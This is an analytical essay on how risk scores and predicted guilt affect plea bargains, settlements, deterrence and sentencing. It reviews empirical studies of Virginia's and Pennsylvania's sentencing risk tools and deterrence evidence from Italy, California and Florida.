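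Siegel and Strulovici (2020), in *Judicial Mechanism Design*, show how severe this conflict can be. They ask what criminal procedure would be best if its designer could set in advance the sentence for each possible body of evidence. The defendant knows whether he is guilty, but the court has only imperfect evidence. In the best procedure, the court first offers a plea bargain, which is a fixed or sometimes random sentence in return for admitting guilt. If the defendant refuses, he goes to trial. The court convicts him if the evidence is stronger than a set threshold, and gives him a harsher sentence than the plea bargain. Otherwise he goes free.

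Suppose that, in the earlier example with three findings, a conviction brings ten months and the court convicts after a strong or medium finding. A guilty defendant expects nine months at trial, so he accepts a plea bargain of just under nine months. An innocent defendant expects less than two weeks and refuses it. Everyone at trial is therefore innocent, and the court knows this, yet it must convict the 4.5% of them whose cases produce a strong or medium finding. If it acquitted everyone, guilty defendants would also refuse the plea bargain, and nobody would be punished.

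In practice some guilty defendants go to trial. Siegel and Strulovici make guilty defendants indifferent between pleading and going to trial, so the system still works if a few refuse to plead, and the evidence then helps tell them apart from the innocent. This makes convictions easier to justify but doesn't remove the judge's temptation to acquit on weaker evidence. If 10 guilty and 100 innocent defendants go to trial, a strong finding implies a 91% chance of guilt and a medium one only 50%. A judge who requires 90% would acquit after medium findings. That would cut a guilty defendant's expected sentence at trial from nine months to five, so he would refuse to plead guilty in return for a sentence of nearly nine.

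The problem also arises for courts that don't care about deterrence. In a later version of *Judicial Mechanism Design*, Siegel and Strulovici (2021) find that the all-or-nothing rule at trial is best even if the only aims are to punish the guilty suitably and spare the innocent. This rule is the least attractive of all possible rules to a guilty defendant thinking of claiming innocence. Siegel and Strulovici suggest that some existing practices may show the value of commitment, such as having juries find the facts while judges set sentences, and not telling jurors what punishment would follow a conviction.

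Those practices solve only part of the problem. A juror who doesn't know the sentence can't acquit because he finds it too harsh, but he can still acquit because people like the defendant rarely steal. To stop him, a court would also have to keep the base rate from him or tell him to ignore it. A judge could similarly receive only the corrected figure, without the predicted guilt, but she may know her district well enough to guess what the correction removed. A higher court might constrain her more by reversing acquittals made despite strong evidence, but it couldn't do so where the law doesn't allow appeals against acquittals.

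Siegel and Strulovici also assume that changing the sentences doesn't change the evidence the court obtains, as long as defendants still report their guilt truthfully. They recognise that this is a strong assumption. It would fail if a judge investigated less when she expected her findings to make no difference.

### Settlements guided by predictions

If the parties settle, no judge rules on the case, but what she would have done still affects the payment. Suppose a worker sues a firm for unpaid wages. Let p be the predicted chance that the worker would win, c the cost of a trial, which the loser pays, and k the amount the firm must pay him if it loses. (Here k is the fine in Chen and Sigstad's settlement model, not the threshold for punishment.)

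At trial, the firm pays k + c with probability p, so its expected loss is (c + k)p. The worker receives k with probability p and pays c with probability 1 − p. His expected gain is

kp − c(1 − p) = (c + k)p − c.

Both sides prefer any payment between these two amounts to a trial. The range is exactly c wide, because a settlement saves the cost of the trial. If they split this saving equally, the firm pays the midpoint, which is the formula given earlier:

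settlement = (c + k)p − c/2.

With k at $100,000, c at $20,000 and p at 60%, the worker expects to gain $52,000 from a trial and the firm expects to lose $72,000, so they settle for $62,000.

Breaking the law raises the firm's expected payment by (c + k) times the increase it causes in the average p. The c/2 cancels because the firm saves half the trial costs whether or not it breaks the law. Guilty and innocent firms therefore pay the same if they have the same p. If every firm of a certain type breaks the law, p is 100% for all of them, and each pays $110,000. If no firm of that type breaks the law, p is zero for all of them, no matter how incriminating the documents are.

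The same thing happens at any base rate if the model uses only facts such as a firm's size and sector. If it gives every firm in a sector a 60% chance of losing, a firm that paid its workers properly will settle for the same $62,000 as one that didn't. This assumes, as Chen and Sigstad do, that the worker can credibly threaten to go to court whether or not the firm paid properly.

That assumption is doubtful when p is low, because the worker expects to lose money at trial if p is below c/(c + k), here about 17%. When a firm in the 5% group has a weak finding against it, the worker pays the firm about $9,300 under the formula, but he would presumably drop the claim instead. These payments mostly reward innocent firms, so removing them reduces the cost of breaking the law in that group from about $64,000 to $56,000.

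Chen and Sigstad also assume that both sides rely only on the prediction, although they acknowledge that the firm can exploit knowing whether it is guilty. That knowledge could restore much of the incentive to comply. In their model, a trial reveals the truth, so an innocent firm would lose nothing at trial and could refuse to settle for any amount, while a guilty firm would lose $120,000 and would gladly settle for less. Refusing to settle would then separate innocent firms from guilty ones, much as refusing a plea bargain does in Siegel and Strulovici's procedure.

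An innocent firm has reason to refuse to settle only if it is confident enough that the judge will find the truth. Suppose she does so in 30% of trials and otherwise follows predicted guilt. In the 99% group, a guilty firm that goes to trial is certain to lose $120,000, while an innocent one has a 70% chance of losing that amount, an expected loss of $84,000. The innocent firm would therefore rather settle for $80,000, and having obeyed the law saves it at most $36,000 in expected trial losses.

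## Deterrence when the score predicts reoffending

A bail or sentencing score can't remove a person's reason to obey the law the way predicted guilt can. However high the score, a court can sentence him only after convicting him, and detain him before trial only after police have arrested him. The score affects how much punishment he can expect if he commits an offence.

More than twenty American jurisdictions were using risk scores at sentencing when Collins (2018) reviewed the practice in *Punishing Risk*. Judges use the scores to help decide how long a sentence should be and whether the offender should serve it in prison or in the community. Collins points out that the tools' developers designed them to help prison staff manage and rehabilitate people who had already been sentenced, and that the developers warned against using them to set sentences.

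### The price of an offence

Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of conviction, and every convicted thief gets 12 months. The expected punishment for a theft is 2.4 months. The court then adopts a risk score and gives high-risk thieves 24 months and low-risk thieves 6. The expected punishment rises to 4.8 months for high-risk people and falls to 1.2 months for low-risk people.

People in both groups still have an incentive to comply, because innocent people are less likely to be convicted than guilty ones. If an innocent person has a 1% chance of a wrongful conviction, the incentive is 4.56 months for high-risk people and 1.14 months for low-risk people, compared with 2.28 months under the uniform sentence. When a court punished on predicted guilt alone, the incentive fell to zero in groups with very high or very low base rates.

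The model that Jung and colleagues use shows where the difference lies. In it, a person offends if

gain from the crime, compared with his best legal alternative ≥ penalty × (chance of conviction if he offends − chance if he doesn't).

Predicted guilt changes the part in brackets, whereas a risk score changes the penalty. The court in the model decides whom to convict but doesn't set the penalty, which varies from person to person because, for example, some people lose more reputation than others. The paper's main result, that crime is lowest when the court requires equally strong evidence against every group, therefore doesn't show whether sentences should depend on risk.

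It also doesn't settle the dispute about COMPAS that opens the paper. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants. The tool's maker replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. The errors in the model of Jung and colleagues are wrongful convictions and acquittals, whereas a COMPAS error is a wrong prediction about what someone will do later. Making wrong predictions equally common in two groups would not give their members equal reasons to obey the law.

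Bail is slightly different because the law doesn't regard detention before trial as punishment, as Collins notes, though a man in jail probably will. Suppose police arrest 30% of thieves and 2% of innocent people, and a high score adds two months in jail before trial. That adds 0.6 months to a thief's expected time in jail and 0.04 months to an innocent person's, so the incentive to comply rises by 0.56 months. But where courts subtract time already spent in jail from the sentence, the two months add jail time only for people who aren't convicted. With the conviction rates above, the incentive then rises by only 0.18 months. Detention before trial may therefore do little to deter crime, even when it is a heavy burden on the innocent people detained.

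### Harcourt's argument that prediction can raise crime

Courts have a limited number of prison places, so longer sentences for some people usually mean shorter ones for others. The law professor Bernard Harcourt used this kind of trade-off to argue against prediction in *Against Prediction* (2007). The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains how it works for policing in his review of the book, *Harcourt contra divinationem* (2007). Suppose members of a minority commit more crime per head, and police therefore move officers from the majority to the minority. More police searches succeed, but members of the majority run less risk of getting caught, so more of them offend. Because the majority is larger, total crime can rise. This is most likely when members of the minority respond weakly to policing, perhaps because they have few legal ways to earn a living.

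The same can happen with sentences. In the next example, 30% of 200 high-risk people and 15% of 800 low-risk people steal when everyone faces 12 months in prison. Courts convict a fifth of the thieves, 12 from the high-risk group and 24 from the low-risk group. Changing the sentence to 24 months for the high-risk group and 6 months for the low-risk group would use the same 432 months of prison time if nobody changed their behaviour. The table shows what happens when people respond to the new sentences. Each month taken off the expected punishment leads another 2.5% of low-risk people to steal.

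| Policy and response | Thefts by high-risk people | Thefts by low-risk people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets 12 months | 60 | 120 | 180 |
| Scores, and high-risk people don't respond | 60 | 144 | 204 |
| Scores, and high-risk people respond as strongly as low-risk people | 48 | 144 | 192 |
| Scores, and they respond twice as strongly | 36 | 144 | 180 |
| Scores, and they respond three times as strongly | 24 | 144 | 168 |

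Crime falls only if high-risk people respond more than twice as strongly as low-risk people, measured in percentage points. Because high-risk people already steal twice as often, a response exactly twice as strong is the same proportional change in both groups. Economists measure proportional responses by elasticity, the percentage change in offending when expected punishment rises by 1%. Roughly speaking, Harcourt's argument holds when the people the score singles out have the lower elasticity.

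*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective* (2018), a reply to Harcourt, argues that profiling is always efficient if the authorities implement it properly. The two positions are closer than they sound. If a court knew how each group responds to longer sentences, it could impose them where they deter most, so knowing who belongs to which group could only help. But a risk score estimates how likely a person is to offend, not how much a longer sentence would deter him. If high-risk people don't respond at all, a court that cared only about deterrence would give the longer sentences to low-risk people, which few people would consider fair.

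The reply also challenges Harcourt's "ratchet effect", the claim that profiling increases the profiled group's share of the prison population, which then seems to justify more profiling. According to the reply, this claim assumes that nobody responds to punishment. That assumption would conflict with Harcourt's argument about rising crime, which requires at least some people to respond.

Other reviewers disagree about what to conclude when nobody knows the elasticities. Peter Moskos finds the claim that profiling raises crime intriguing, "but more as theory than as practice", and thinks the book is weakest where it relies on offenders being rational. Shalizi sees no reason to think profiling helps in any controversial case, because its supporters haven't tried to measure how different groups respond. But he accepts obvious uses, such as concentrating on men when looking for rapists. Not knowing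 the elasticities seems a good reason to avoid claiming that scores deter crime, but it isn't evidence that scores cause crime.

Jung and colleagues identify conditions under which profiling gives the best or the worst possible result. In their policing model, searches even out the two groups' crime rates. Suppose the groups differ only in how much their members stand to gain from crime. Profiling then leads to the lowest crime rate possible with that number of searches if each additional search deters fewer people than the one before, and the highest if each deters more. The second case could arise if people ignore a small risk of getting caught but take a large one seriously, and the police would then do better to concentrate their searches on one group.

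Supporters of risk-based sentencing can also answer that deterrence isn't its main purpose. *Forks Over Knives* (Greene, Shmueli and colleagues, 2020) describes the older policy of "selective incapacitation", which uses statistics to pick out likely reoffenders and keep them away from the public. In the example, the new sentences keep high-risk thieves in prison for 144 more months in total and low-risk thieves for 144 fewer. If high-risk thieves would commit more crimes per month of freedom than low-risk thieves, the new sentences prevent some crime even when the threat of a longer sentence deters nobody. A fall in crime after a court adopts scores would therefore not by itself show that Harcourt was wrong about deterrence.

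### Facts a person can change

The PSA adds points for youth and for a criminal record. If a judge sentenced by such a score, both would increase the punishment for the next offence, but only the record would give a person an extra reason to avoid a conviction now, because a conviction would add to it.

Suppose a conviction adds 6 months to the sentence for any later offence, and a man thinks he has a 50% chance of being convicted again. If he is convicted of theft today, he faces 12 months now plus an expected 3 months later. With a 20% chance of conviction, his expected punishment for the theft is 3 months, instead of 2.4 without the later increase. The extra 0.6 months won't deter a man who is sure this theft will be his last, or one who never thinks more than a few weeks ahead. Age can't have this effect, because a man will turn 23 on the same day whether or not he steals.

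Once a defendant has a record, it works much like his age, in that it makes the consequences of his next offence worse but he can't get rid of it by behaving well. Facts that expire give him more reason to behave well. The PSA, for example, counts hearings missed in the past two years separately from older ones, so a defendant can improve his score by turning up to every hearing for two years.

Sanchirico's argument for keeping a defendant's record from jurors doesn't apply at sentencing, because the court has already found him guilty. A record that lengthens his sentence widens the difference in expected punishment between offending and complying, apart from the small risk of a wrongful conviction.

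### How people respond to longer sentences

Researchers have found several cases where otherwise similar people faced different penalties for the same new offence. None of these penalties came from a risk score, but the cases help to show how much a change in penalty can affect reoffending.

The closest parallel is Italy's collective pardon. On 1 August 2006, almost 22,000 people, more than a third of all Italian prisoners, were released early. Anyone who committed another crime within five years and was sentenced to more than two years for it would also have to serve the rest of the old sentence, so the added punishment for a serious new offence differed from person to person. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Prison*, studied 20,950 of those released, who had between 1 and 35 months left to serve. Among people with the same original sentence, the time left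 depended only on when they had entered prison, which was probably close to random.

Within seven months, 11.5% were back in prison. Each additional month of surcharge reduced the chance of return by 0.16 percentage points, a relative drop of a little over 1%. People with longer surcharges had also served less of their sentences, so the data can't fully separate the effect of the threat from the effect of time in prison. If time served has no effect on reoffending, the elasticity is −0.74 over seven months and about −0.45 over a year. If time in prison makes people less likely to reoffend, as some research suggests, the threat must have been even more effective.

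The Italian data also bear on Harcourt's argument. Drago and colleagues compared groups that reoffend at very different rates and found no significant differences in how the groups responded.

| Group | Back in prison within seven months | Reduction per extra month, in percentage points | Reduction as a share of the group's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 32 | 14.4% | 0.19 | 1.3% |
| Over 44 | 7.0% | 0.10 | 1.4% |
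| Unmarried | 13.0% | 0.19 | 1.5% |
| Married | 7.8% | 0.12 | 1.5% |

If groups defined by a risk score also responded in equal proportion, moving a small amount of punishment from low-risk to high-risk people would leave total crime about the same, rather than reducing it as supporters might hope or increasing it as Harcourt feared. The pattern has exceptions, though. People aged 38 to 44 responded more strongly than the rest, and people with original sentences of more than 69 months hardly responded at all, although they reoffended about as often as others with long sentences. Everyone in the data had also been to prison, so even the lowest-risk people among them may differ from the first-time offenders who would get a low score in court.

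California's three-strikes law brought a much larger change. A person with two convictions for serious or violent felonies, known as strikes, faced 25 years to life for any further felony. *Does Three Strikes Deter* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2007) compared people who had two strikes with people who had also been tried for a second strike but were convicted of a lesser offence. The comparison works if chance largely decided which conviction a defendant got. As a check, the paper made the same comparison in states without such a law.

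The threat of a longer sentence reduced offending by about 20%, according to *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009), which puts several studies on a common scale. The expected sentence had risen from about 60 months to at least 260, so the elasticity was only around −0.07. Iyengar's study of the same law implies about −0.10. Because strikes are part of a person's record, the law is a crude form of sentencing by risk. But the comparison starts with people who already have at least one strike, so it can't show whether the law discouraged anyone from getting a first one.

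Lee and McCrary's own study concerns age, which no one can change. In Florida, juvenile courts normally deal with offences committed before a person's 18th birthday and adult courts with later ones. The researchers followed 64,073 young people whom police had arrested before they turned 17. Those arrested just after turning 18 had about a 17% chance of being convicted as adults and sent to prison or jail, compared with about 3% for those arrested just before. Their expected sentence was about 230% longer. If young people respond to such threats, arrests should drop suddenly at 18, because punishment rises suddenly then while maturity, schooling and work change only gradually.

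Arrests for serious crimes fell by an estimated 1.8%, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a fall of 11% or more. To make sure that police discretion did not hide a real drop, Lee and McCrary counted only offences such as robbery and burglary, which an officer is unlikely to overlook just because the suspect is a minor. Adult penalties did seem to reduce crime, probably by keeping more people locked up. People arrested just after turning 18 were less likely to be arrested again within 30 days.

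| Study | Change in expected sentence | Change in offending | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drago and colleagues, Italy | 1 month longer | about 1.4% lower | −0.74 over seven months, about −0.45 over a year |
| Helland and Tabarrok, California | at least 300% longer | about 20% lower | about −0.07 |
| Lee and McCrary, Florida | about 230% longer | 1.8% lower, possibly no change | between 0 and −0.05, or up to −0.13 in their model of offenders' choices |

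Italians under 25 responded about as strongly as older people, so youth alone probably doesn't explain why the Florida result is so much weaker than the Italian one. Ignorance of the law may not explain it either, because Lee and McCrary cite interviews in which young offenders knew that adult courts were harsher, including a twelve-year-old who had heard it from police at school. They think many offenders look only a short way ahead, so a long sentence seems little worse than a short one. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker that reviewed this research, suggests that recent experience of prison may have made the threat unusually powerful in Italy.

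The Florida result is discouraging for risk scores. The PSA tends to give high scores to young people with an arrest record, and in Florida this group barely reacted when the expected punishment for crime more than tripled. If low-risk people respond even moderately to shorter sentences, Harcourt's condition could be met. But the study includes no low-risk group for comparison, and the Italian results suggest that high-risk and low-risk groups might not differ much in how they respond.

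### Whether people would know their own price

A released Italian prisoner could work out the extra time he would serve for a new crime from the date his original sentence would have ended, but a person thinking of stealing from a car would find it much harder to predict what a score would add to his sentence. In a 2018 Iowa case that Greene and colleagues describe, one tool rated a man as high-risk for another sexual offence and a second rated him as average. Even someone who knew his score would have to guess how closely the judge would follow it. Judges who are lenient towards young defendants, as Virginia's have been, can cancel out much of the added punishment that a high score would otherwise bring.

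People may also react to the idea of a machine setting the punishment. Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, asked 209 people to read about one of two offences. One offender had refused to pick up after a dog and got two hours of community service. The other had set fire to dry grass, which burned ten hectares of forest, and got a year in prison. Some participants read that a judge had chosen the sentence, and others that an AI program had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much the punishment would discourage people from doing the same.

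The average rating was 4.46 for the AI and 4.14 for the judge. After adjusting for age, sex, income and several opinions, the researchers estimated the AI's advantage at about half a point. The difference was significant in the dog owner's case but not in the fire case. The researchers suggest that people may see a human judge as better able to express moral condemnation of a serious crime, but they did not test this. Participants rated the two kinds of sentence about equally fair, so a belief that machines are fairer doesn't seem to explain the result.

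This is weak evidence about real deterrence. Students recruited the participants, mostly from their fellow students, friends and relatives. The groups also differed, since 71% of those who read about the AI were women, compared with 48% of those who read about a judge. Grolleau and colleagues asked participants about other people's behaviour rather than their own, because few participants would be close to committing either offence and their own plans would have revealed little. In both stories the offender was guilty and the sentence was the same whether the AI or a judge chose it, whereas a risk score matters for deterrence mainly because it changes the sentence. The AI also replaced the judge instead of advising one.

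A more direct test would follow people who knew that their courts had begun to sentence by risk, and compare those who would now face a harsher sentence for an offence with those who would face a lighter one. Virginia's recidivism figures come closer to this than a survey can, because judges there saw risk scores before passing sentence. But the figures combine the effect of the threat of punishment with the effect of time spent in prison.

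## What happened to sentences when courts adopted risk scores

By August 2023, 27 American states used some form of risk assessment at sentencing, and in six others at least one county used or permitted it, according to Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023). Few researchers have measured how this changed sentences. The best evidence comes from Virginia, whose sentencing commission records every felony sentence. Virginia's tool covered only some offenders, so researchers can compare them with the rest before and after the state adopted it.

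### Virginia's tool

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. *Assessing Risk* explains that the state feared this would ruin the prison system's finances, so it turned to risk assessment to keep more nonviolent offenders out of prison. The legislature wanted to divert 25% of them from jail or prison. The new sentencing commission tried a tool in six court circuits and launched a revised version statewide on 1 July 2002.

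The main study of the results is Stevenson and Doleac (2024), *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*. A longer draft with the same title, Stevenson and Doleac (2019), describes the tool in detail. The commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders to find which facts predicted a new felony conviction within three years of their return to the community. Its score uses the type of offence, criminal record, age, gender, employment and marital status. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine for having been locked up five or more times as an adult. The 21-year-old from the parked cars would get those 13 points if he were convicted of felony larceny in Virginia.

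The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud felonies for whom the state's guidelines recommend jail or prison. It excludes anyone with a violent conviction. The commission chose a cut-off score meant to pick out the 25% of offenders with the lowest risk. An offender who scores below it has a tick on his sheet in a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". If the guidelines recommend jail (up to 12 months), alternative punishment means probation or another punishment outside jail. If they recommend a longer term in prison, it can also mean a shorter term in jail.

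The judge sees the box on the front page and can find the score further inside, but the sheet does not include the offender's probability of reoffending. Virginia's guidelines are voluntary, though a judge who departs from them has to give written reasons. If the box is ticked, she can choose the alternative punishment without giving reasons.

A prosecutor or probation officer fills in the sheet before sentencing. Most felony cases end in guilty pleas, often with a sentence the prosecutor has negotiated and the judge only approves. Findings about how Virginia's judges used the scores therefore partly reflect what prosecutors did.

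### How sentences changed

Stevenson and Doleac first showed that the recommendation affected sentences by comparing offenders just above and just below the cut-off. A point or two makes little difference to a person's risk, and the two groups had similar ages, records and recommended sentences. Those just above the cut-off, who didn't get a tick, were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison. According to the appendix, their sentences were 1.75 months longer, in a group whose average was 10.7 months.

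The researchers estimated the effect on everyone by comparing offenders the tool covered with other felony offenders, before and after July 2002. The next table gives the appendix's estimates, based on 64,675 cases over four years. The last column gives the 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Estimated change | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 1.0 point higher | 0.7 lower to 2.7 higher |
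| Sentence length | 4% longer | 0.4% shorter to 9% longer |
| New felony conviction within three years of sentencing | 0.8 points higher | 0.3 lower to 1.9 higher |

None of these changes is clearly different from zero, and the ranges rule out any large fall in incarceration or reoffending. Reoffending rose by 1.6 points when measured by new felony convictions within three years of release, an increase that chance alone would be unlikely to produce. Most of the study's other measures show no clear change.

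Incarceration did not fall, which is surprising because the tool could only recommend leniency. Judges apparently treated the absence of a recommendation as advice to be strict. The 2019 draft estimates that sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of offenders with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Judges diverted only 44% of the offenders recommended for diversion, and 16% of those who were not.

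Moving prison time from low-risk to high-risk offenders should still have prevented some crime, but probably not much. The appendix reports an AUC of 0.579 for the tool, not far above the 0.5 of a coin toss. Among offenders who stayed out of jail, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the highest-scoring tenth than in the lowest-scoring tenth. Suppose the ticks keep an extra 6% of the 250 lowest-risk people in every 1,000 offenders out of custody, which is 15 people, and judges lock up 15 high-risk people instead. If the two groups' reconviction rates differ by 14 points, this would prevent only about two reconvictions per 1,000 offenders. The study could not reliably detect an effect that small, so it is much better evidence against the large gains some simulations had predicted than against a modest one.

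The effect on deterrence was probably small too. Going by the studies from Italy, California and Florida, a 10% longer sentence reduces offending by at most about 7%, and shorter sentences for low-risk people would offset some of that reduction.

Any effect also seems to have faded. The jump in sentences at the cut-off was largest in the tool's first two years, and the draft's estimates for most later periods are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The share of low-risk offenders whom judges diverted fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% by 2017. In 2013 the commission revised the tool and dropped employment and marital status, but Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the revision changed sentences.

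### A tool meant to lengthen sentences

Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders in July 2001, which could only raise the recommended sentence. Scoring above the first of three cut-offs raised the top of an offender's recommended range by 50%, and the higher cut-offs raised it by 100% and 300%. Offenders just above the first cut-off received sentences about 34% longer than those just below it.

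But the overall effect on people convicted of rape was the opposite of what the commission intended. The 2019 draft finds that their chance of incarceration fell by 5 percentage points and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Judges became more lenient towards low scorers, and this outweighed their added severity towards high scorers.

Judges may have been more lenient because a low score gave them political cover. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that it was easier to be lenient when they could point to a second opinion, and the Kentucky results are consistent with this explanation. Stevenson and Doleac think it more likely than the alternative, that judges learned from the tool that they had overestimated how dangerous these offenders were. The tool only ranks offenders against one another, and gives no reoffending rates.

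Fear of blame can't explain everything, however. *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023) finds that sentences for sexual assault became longer after the tool was introduced. The difference may have to do with the guidelines, because the score also became an input to the recommended sentence for sexual assault, but not for rape. Judges in sexual assault cases were therefore responding to a change in the state's advice as well as to the extra boxes.

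### A more favourable study of the same state

Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) describes another Virginia study, led by the management scientist Yi-Jen Ho, of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions. The algorithm's recommendations made low-risk offenders more likely to avoid incarceration, by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny, and shortened jail terms by nearly a month on average. Ho concludes that following the recommendations reduces incarceration and reoffending.

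The two studies' findings on incarceration are easy to reconcile because they cover different groups. Ho's figures are about offenders who were recommended for leniency, while Stevenson and Doleac's overall estimate also includes those who weren't. Suppose the tool recommends diversion for 300 of 1,000 offenders, and judges divert 18 more of those 300 than before but 18 fewer of the other 700. Ho's approach would show that the recommendation helped those who received it, but the number of people in custody would stay the same. Stevenson and Doleac found a similar benefit from the recommendation for people just below the cut-off.

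The disagreement about reoffending is more serious. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment and the judge agreed, about 14% of offenders reoffended. When the judge incarcerated the offender anyway, 25.7% did, according to Tulane University. Ho treats this gap as evidence that the tool can identify people courts can safely divert from incarceration.

But the judges chose whom to lock up, and they may have picked the riskier people among those the tool rated as low-risk, such as a man who had threatened a witness or kept missing treatment. If so, the gap shows that judges had useful private information and were right to override the tool, which is nearly the opposite of Ho's advice to follow it more often. The gap could also arise if jail itself made people more likely to reoffend. The comparison at the cut-off is a better test of this because it doesn't depend on whom the judge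 picked. In the 2019 draft, people just above the cut-off went to jail more often but were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years of sentencing, and 6 points less likely within seven. Much of the three-year difference probably reflects time spent locked up, but neither figure suggests that diverting more people near the cut-off would have reduced reoffending.

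### Young defendants and Black defendants

After courts adopted the tool, sentences for people under 23 became about 12% longer relative to those for older people, and their relative chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points. These changes are small given how heavily the score counts youth. Judges continued to treat young offenders leniently, whether or not there was a recommendation to divert them.

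The tool doesn't use race, but white offenders were 11 percentage points more likely to be rated low-risk than Black offenders with the same recommended sentence. Earlier imprisonment, employment, gender and marital status contributed most to the difference in scores. According to another abstract of the Virginia study, on the AI Incident Database's page for *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, judges followed recommendations for leniency more often for white defendants than for Black ones. Ho likewise found that Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get an alternative punishment, and that their jail terms were about a month longer on average.

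Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly even before the tool was adopted. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in that gap across the state, though they can't rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. In their 2019 draft, they found that sentences for Black defendants became about 17% longer relative to those for white defendants in the courts that seemed to respond most to the tool. This result was exploratory, and those courts may have differed from the others in other ways.

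Ho also found that the recommendations reduced the leniency judges usually show women. This is an improvement if the leniency came from prejudice, but less clearly so if judges were trying not to separate mothers from their children.

### If judges had followed every recommendation

Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had followed the tool. The results depend on how "following" is defined, because an alternative to prison can be a shorter term in jail. The next table shows four versions of the simulation from the appendix, in percentage points. The last two columns show how much worse one group would have fared than its comparison group.

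| Rule | Change in incarceration | Under 23, relative to older people | Black, relative to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. No low-risk offender goes to jail or prison | −19.3 | +12.1 | +3.4 |
| B. As A, but low-risk offenders facing prison get 12 months in jail | −7.3 | +7.6 | −0.2 |
| C. As B, and all others get the average sentence for their score and guidelines | +4.7 | +11.4 | −2.3 |
| D. As A, and all others get that average sentence | −7.3 | +15.8 | +1.2 |

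Rules C and D probably overstate incarceration. An average sentence is above zero if even one similar offender went to jail, so under these rules nearly everyone without a recommendation goes into custody.

The published paper concludes that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young. The table suggests that this disadvantage is mostly relative to older offenders. About 27% of the offenders were under 23, so under rule A incarceration would fall by roughly 10 points for them and 23 points for older people. In the simulation, incarceration of young people rises only under rules C and D, which also remove the leniency that judges show to young people with high scores.

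The results for race are less consistent. None of the four differences in incarceration is clearly distinguishable from zero, but under rule A, sentences for Black defendants would become about 18% longer relative to those for white defendants. White offenders get low scores more often, so they benefit more than Black offenders when judges treat low scores more leniently.

Because of the selective labels problem, the simulation can't show how much crime full compliance would have caused or prevented.

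### Pennsylvania's ten years of work

Pennsylvania's legislature ordered its sentencing commission to develop a risk tool in 2010, and courts began using it in July 2020. Pruss's *Ghosting the Machine* reports that the commission received more than 100 public statements from 2017 to 2019, nearly all of them hostile. Critics expected the tool to reproduce racial bias, and probation officers expected it to add to their work. The commission responded by removing the most disputed parts. It switched from predicting arrests to predicting convictions, dropped a separate scale for violent crime after an outside audit found too many false alarms, and no longer showed judges the score.

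Only a small box on the judge's form remained. The tool still scores people from 0 to 18 on factors such as age and earlier convictions, and classes them as low, typical or high risk. The box contains "Additional Information", a recommendation to order a report on the offender's background, if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is typical.

Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, along with probation officers and commission staff. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". Even those who supported risk assessment in general disliked this tool. Judges who agree to such an interview probably know more about risk tools than most, so other judges may be even less likely to use it. Pruss also cites the commission's own first analysis, which found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

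Pruss blames the courts' organisation, rather than simple distrust of algorithms, for these judges' response to the tool. Counties differed in when they ordered background reports, information about the tool didn't reach judges properly, and the commission's changes had left little in it worth using. By increasing the number of reports, the tool may also have given probation departments more work and made defendants wait longer in jail.

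A judge who cared only about accuracy would have ignored the box too. Suppose 20% of offenders are low-risk and 15% of them will be reconvicted, 20% are high-risk and 50% of them will be, and the remaining 60% have a risk of 30%. Because the box uses the same words for low and high risk, "Additional Information" raises the judge's estimate only from the average of 31% to 32.5%. If her threshold for a prison sentence is close to the typical risk, the box also prompts her to seek more information about the wrong people, because a background report is most likely to change her decision about offenders near that threshold.

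Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research on bail and sentencing and concluded that risk tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on judges' decisions, and that judges often override them. Their searches were targeted, not exhaustive, so they may have missed some studies. The research is also overwhelmingly American, and courts elsewhere that have career judges or stricter sentencing rules might respond quite differently.

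### What judges were trying to do

Stevenson and Doleac used Virginia's records to test one explanation for the overrides, which is that judges see risks the score misses. If that is right, a better prediction should account for some of the overrides. They built one with a more advanced method, used more of the court's data, and included race. They then compared the sentences of different groups with and without taking that prediction into account.

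| Group | Sentence compared with others who had the same score, guidelines and judge | After also allowing for the second prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Under 23 | 23% shorter | 23% shorter |
| Women | 12% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Unemployed | 7% shorter | 7% shorter |
| Black | 12% longer | 13% longer |

The figures in the appendix hardly change, so risk in the court's records doesn't explain these differences. But the second prediction was only slightly better than Virginia's tool, with an AUC of 0.591, and it omits anything not in the records, such as a job offer or a sincere apology. The test is therefore evidence against the idea that judges were correcting the tool's calculations, but not against the idea that they used private information.

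The leniency towards young people is the clearest sign that judges have another aim. Judges know that young people reoffend more often, but American courts have long regarded them as less blameworthy. According to *Assessing Risk*, states that use risk at sentencing generally follow a theory by Norval Morris, in which the punishment an offender deserves sets the maximum, and risk affects the sentence only below that maximum. If a young offender deserves less, his maximum is lower, however high his score. Part of the leniency may simply be due to judges giving an offender's record more weight than the tool does. A young man gets many of his points for his age, so he usually has a shorter record than an older man with the same score.

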